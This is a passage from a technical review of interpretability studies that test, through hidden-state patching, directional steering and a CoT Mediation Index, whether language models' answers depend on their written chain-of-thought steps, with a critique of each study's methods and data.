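The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a chain of about 170 tokens and 16 layers allows about 2,700 patches per question. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.6% of questions. The actual patches succeeded much more often: on the questions where the chain failed, the median share of successful patches was 8.1%. Still, identifying the successful patches requires knowing the right answer. A fairer comparison would be to sample 2,700 ordinary chains per question and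 count the questions with at least one right answer.

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the hidden state matters. They took about 65,000 successful patches on 100 questions and replaced each stored state with a random vector of the same size. The random vectors still led to the right answer in 20.7% of cases. So the content mattered for most of the patches, but for about a fifth of them almost any disturbance at that position would have led to the right answer.

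The text that the model wrote after a patch suggests how the patches worked:

| Reply after the patch | Share with the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| Complete steps in words | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One shortened step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it did little better than with an ordinary direct prompt, so the transplanted states seldom supplied the answer. They helped mainly when they caused the model to write steps, even though it had been prompted not to.

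Where the successful states came from also supports this. Patches from verbs worked in 41.8% of cases, compared with 19.2% for patches from the results of calculations and 13.2% for patches from the numbers used in those calculations. The success rate also fell from 33.6% for patches from the first quarter of the chain to 22.0% for patches from the last. If the states mainly carried partial solutions, we would expect patches from later states and from calculated results to work best.

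When the model had enough room to write, transferring the hidden state from a single token position and layer in the first quarter of the chain let it solve 80% of the questions, close to the CoT prompt's 84.6%. Little of a solution exists to transfer that early, but the state can start a new chain. Late states did best only when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, and even then the researchers had to search through at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

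In Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model in the study, patches worked best in the last layer, where 35.3% succeeded. Like Sinii and colleagues' last-layer steering vector, such a patch can change only which token the model outputs first. The run then continues as if someone had typed that token after the direct prompt.

For example, in one problem Josh buys a house for \$80,000, spends \$50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Llama's chain of thought gave his profit as \$120,000. When the last-layer hidden state from the word "increases" was patched into the direct run, the answer began with that word. The patch supplied only this first word, and the model wrote out the rest of the solution, calculating a new value of \$200,000 and the correct profit of \$70,000.

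Patches in lower layers can have more effect because they also change keys and values that later tokens attend to. The success rates alone don't show how much of the effect comes from those changes and how much from the choice of the first word. Researchers could test this by adding the first word of each successful reply after the direct prompt and checking how often the model still gets the right answer.

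### A direction for each question

In the later study, Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the last hidden state of each direct prompt towards the question's own direction. This gave Llama 3.1 8B a higher average accuracy than a CoT prompt did, with about a tenth of the tokens. They conclude that there are shorter ways to reach this accuracy than writing out a chain.

But that token count excludes most of the computation. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas first generated a chain of thought. They then patched each of its hidden states, 185 on average, into a separate direct run and recorded which ones led to the correct answer. In Llama, about 17% did. So the experiment shows that a suitable hidden state exists, but not that the model could produce it without the chain. They also trained a regression model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, and accuracy stayed at the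 level of the direct prompt.

The use of correct answers matters most when there are few options. On true/false questions about logical expressions, the directions raised accuracy from 58% to 100% with replies of about three tokens, while the CoT prompt reached 84%. The directions may do little more here than make the correct word more likely.

Rotating towards the average of the unsuccessful states gave 7% accuracy on the same questions, far below guessing. That fits the idea that the directions encode particular answers, although replies with no readable answer also counted as wrong. A better test would build a direction for each question in the same way from states that led to one particular wrong answer. If the model then gave that wrong answer about as often as it gave the right one with the original directions, the directions would be steering it to particular answers rather than helping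 it solve the problems.

Arithmetic problems have too many possible answers for such a simple explanation, and here the model still wrote steps:

| Task | Direct prompt | CoT prompt (tokens) | Question's own direction (tokens) | Average direction for the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 9% | 85% (179) | 86% (39) | 32% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0% | 66% (140) | 82% (55) | 48% |

In one GSM8K problem, Ali has \$21 and gets half of Leila's \$100. The model answered 121 with the direct prompt, but after the rotation it wrote "\$21 + \$50 = \$71". It wrote out the addition but not the division of 100 by 2. Results like this suggest that the model can do without many of the tokens in ordinary chains, but not that it can do without steps altogether. Other studies also found unnecessary tokens by deleting low-scoring steps.

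Averaged directions gave no overall gain across the 25 tasks, but they helped a lot on these two, and the pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B. A likely reason is that almost every arithmetic question benefits from written steps, so the averaged direction still pushes the model towards writing them. This is compatible with reading (c), that the instruction to reason step by step helps only by making step-like tokens more probable.

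Mehrafarin and Konstas also found systematic differences between successful and unsuccessful states. A linear probe could tell them apart on new questions from the same task with an average AUC of 0.84 in Llama. Probes trained on one task also worked on others, but less well, with an average AUC of 0.66. Control probes showed that position in the chain doesn't fully explain the difference, but token type still might, because states at verbs had worked much better than states at numbers in the earlier study.

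### Measuring bypass layer by layer

The patching studies asked whether hidden states from a chain can be sufficient for an answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, asked whether the answer needs them, in 11 models with up to 40 layers. They ran each question in two versions, one with written steps and one without. At layer $\ell$, they replaced the hidden states at the steps with states from the version without steps and measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell, $\Delta_{\text{CoT}}$. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the steps, which gave $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. Apart from safeguards for very small numbers, their CoT Mediation Index (CMI) is

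$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{CoT}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{CoT}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

If replacing the states at the steps lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control lowers it by 1, the index is 0.5. If the control lowers it by at least as much as the replacement does, the index is zero, however large both effects are. Bypass is the remainder, $1 - \text{CMI}_\ell$.

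The table shows average results for six of the models on StrategyQA. The last column gives the average share of layers with an index above zero.

| Model | Mean CMI | Layers above zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.0% |

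Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusions that models often write plausible steps without depending on them, and that training for reasoning increases this dependence more than model size does. They used only 20 StrategyQA questions, and the "steps" were facts and evidence from the dataset, not text that the models had written. The results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are also identical in every column, which may be a copying error.

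Another problem is that some of the states that replace the steps may contain the answer itself. In the version without steps, the correct answer comes right after the question, and the method copies states from the same token positions. If the copied states do contain the answer, its probability would fall very little, even in a model that normally relies on its steps.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the index was zero in 17 of 20 cases and below 0.01 in the rest. The prompts for these questions contained only the sentence "Let's think step by step", followed immediately by the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe the result as almost complete bypass, but the prompts contained no reasoning steps for the model to bypass.

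In the one test with worked calculations, DialoGPT-large averaged 0.37 on the index, compared with 0.014 on StrategyQA. Its scores ranged from zero on five problems to 0.868 on another. The test covered 20 GSM8K problems and only this one model, an older chat model.

Even with better data, a low average over layers would not show that a model's answer is independent of its written steps. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that later positions may read the steps in an early layer. If the answer position has already copied the information from the written "3" by layer 10, replacing the state at the "3" in layer 20 changes nothing. The average would therefore be low if the steps were read early and in only a few layers, even if the answer depended on them completely.

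This cannot explain the result for Qwen3-4B, whose index was zero even in the lowest layers, where replacing the states is almost the same as replacing the text. But the control positions came from the rest of the prompt, which includes the question, so the zero means only that the supplied facts mattered no more to the answer than an equal number of those other tokens.
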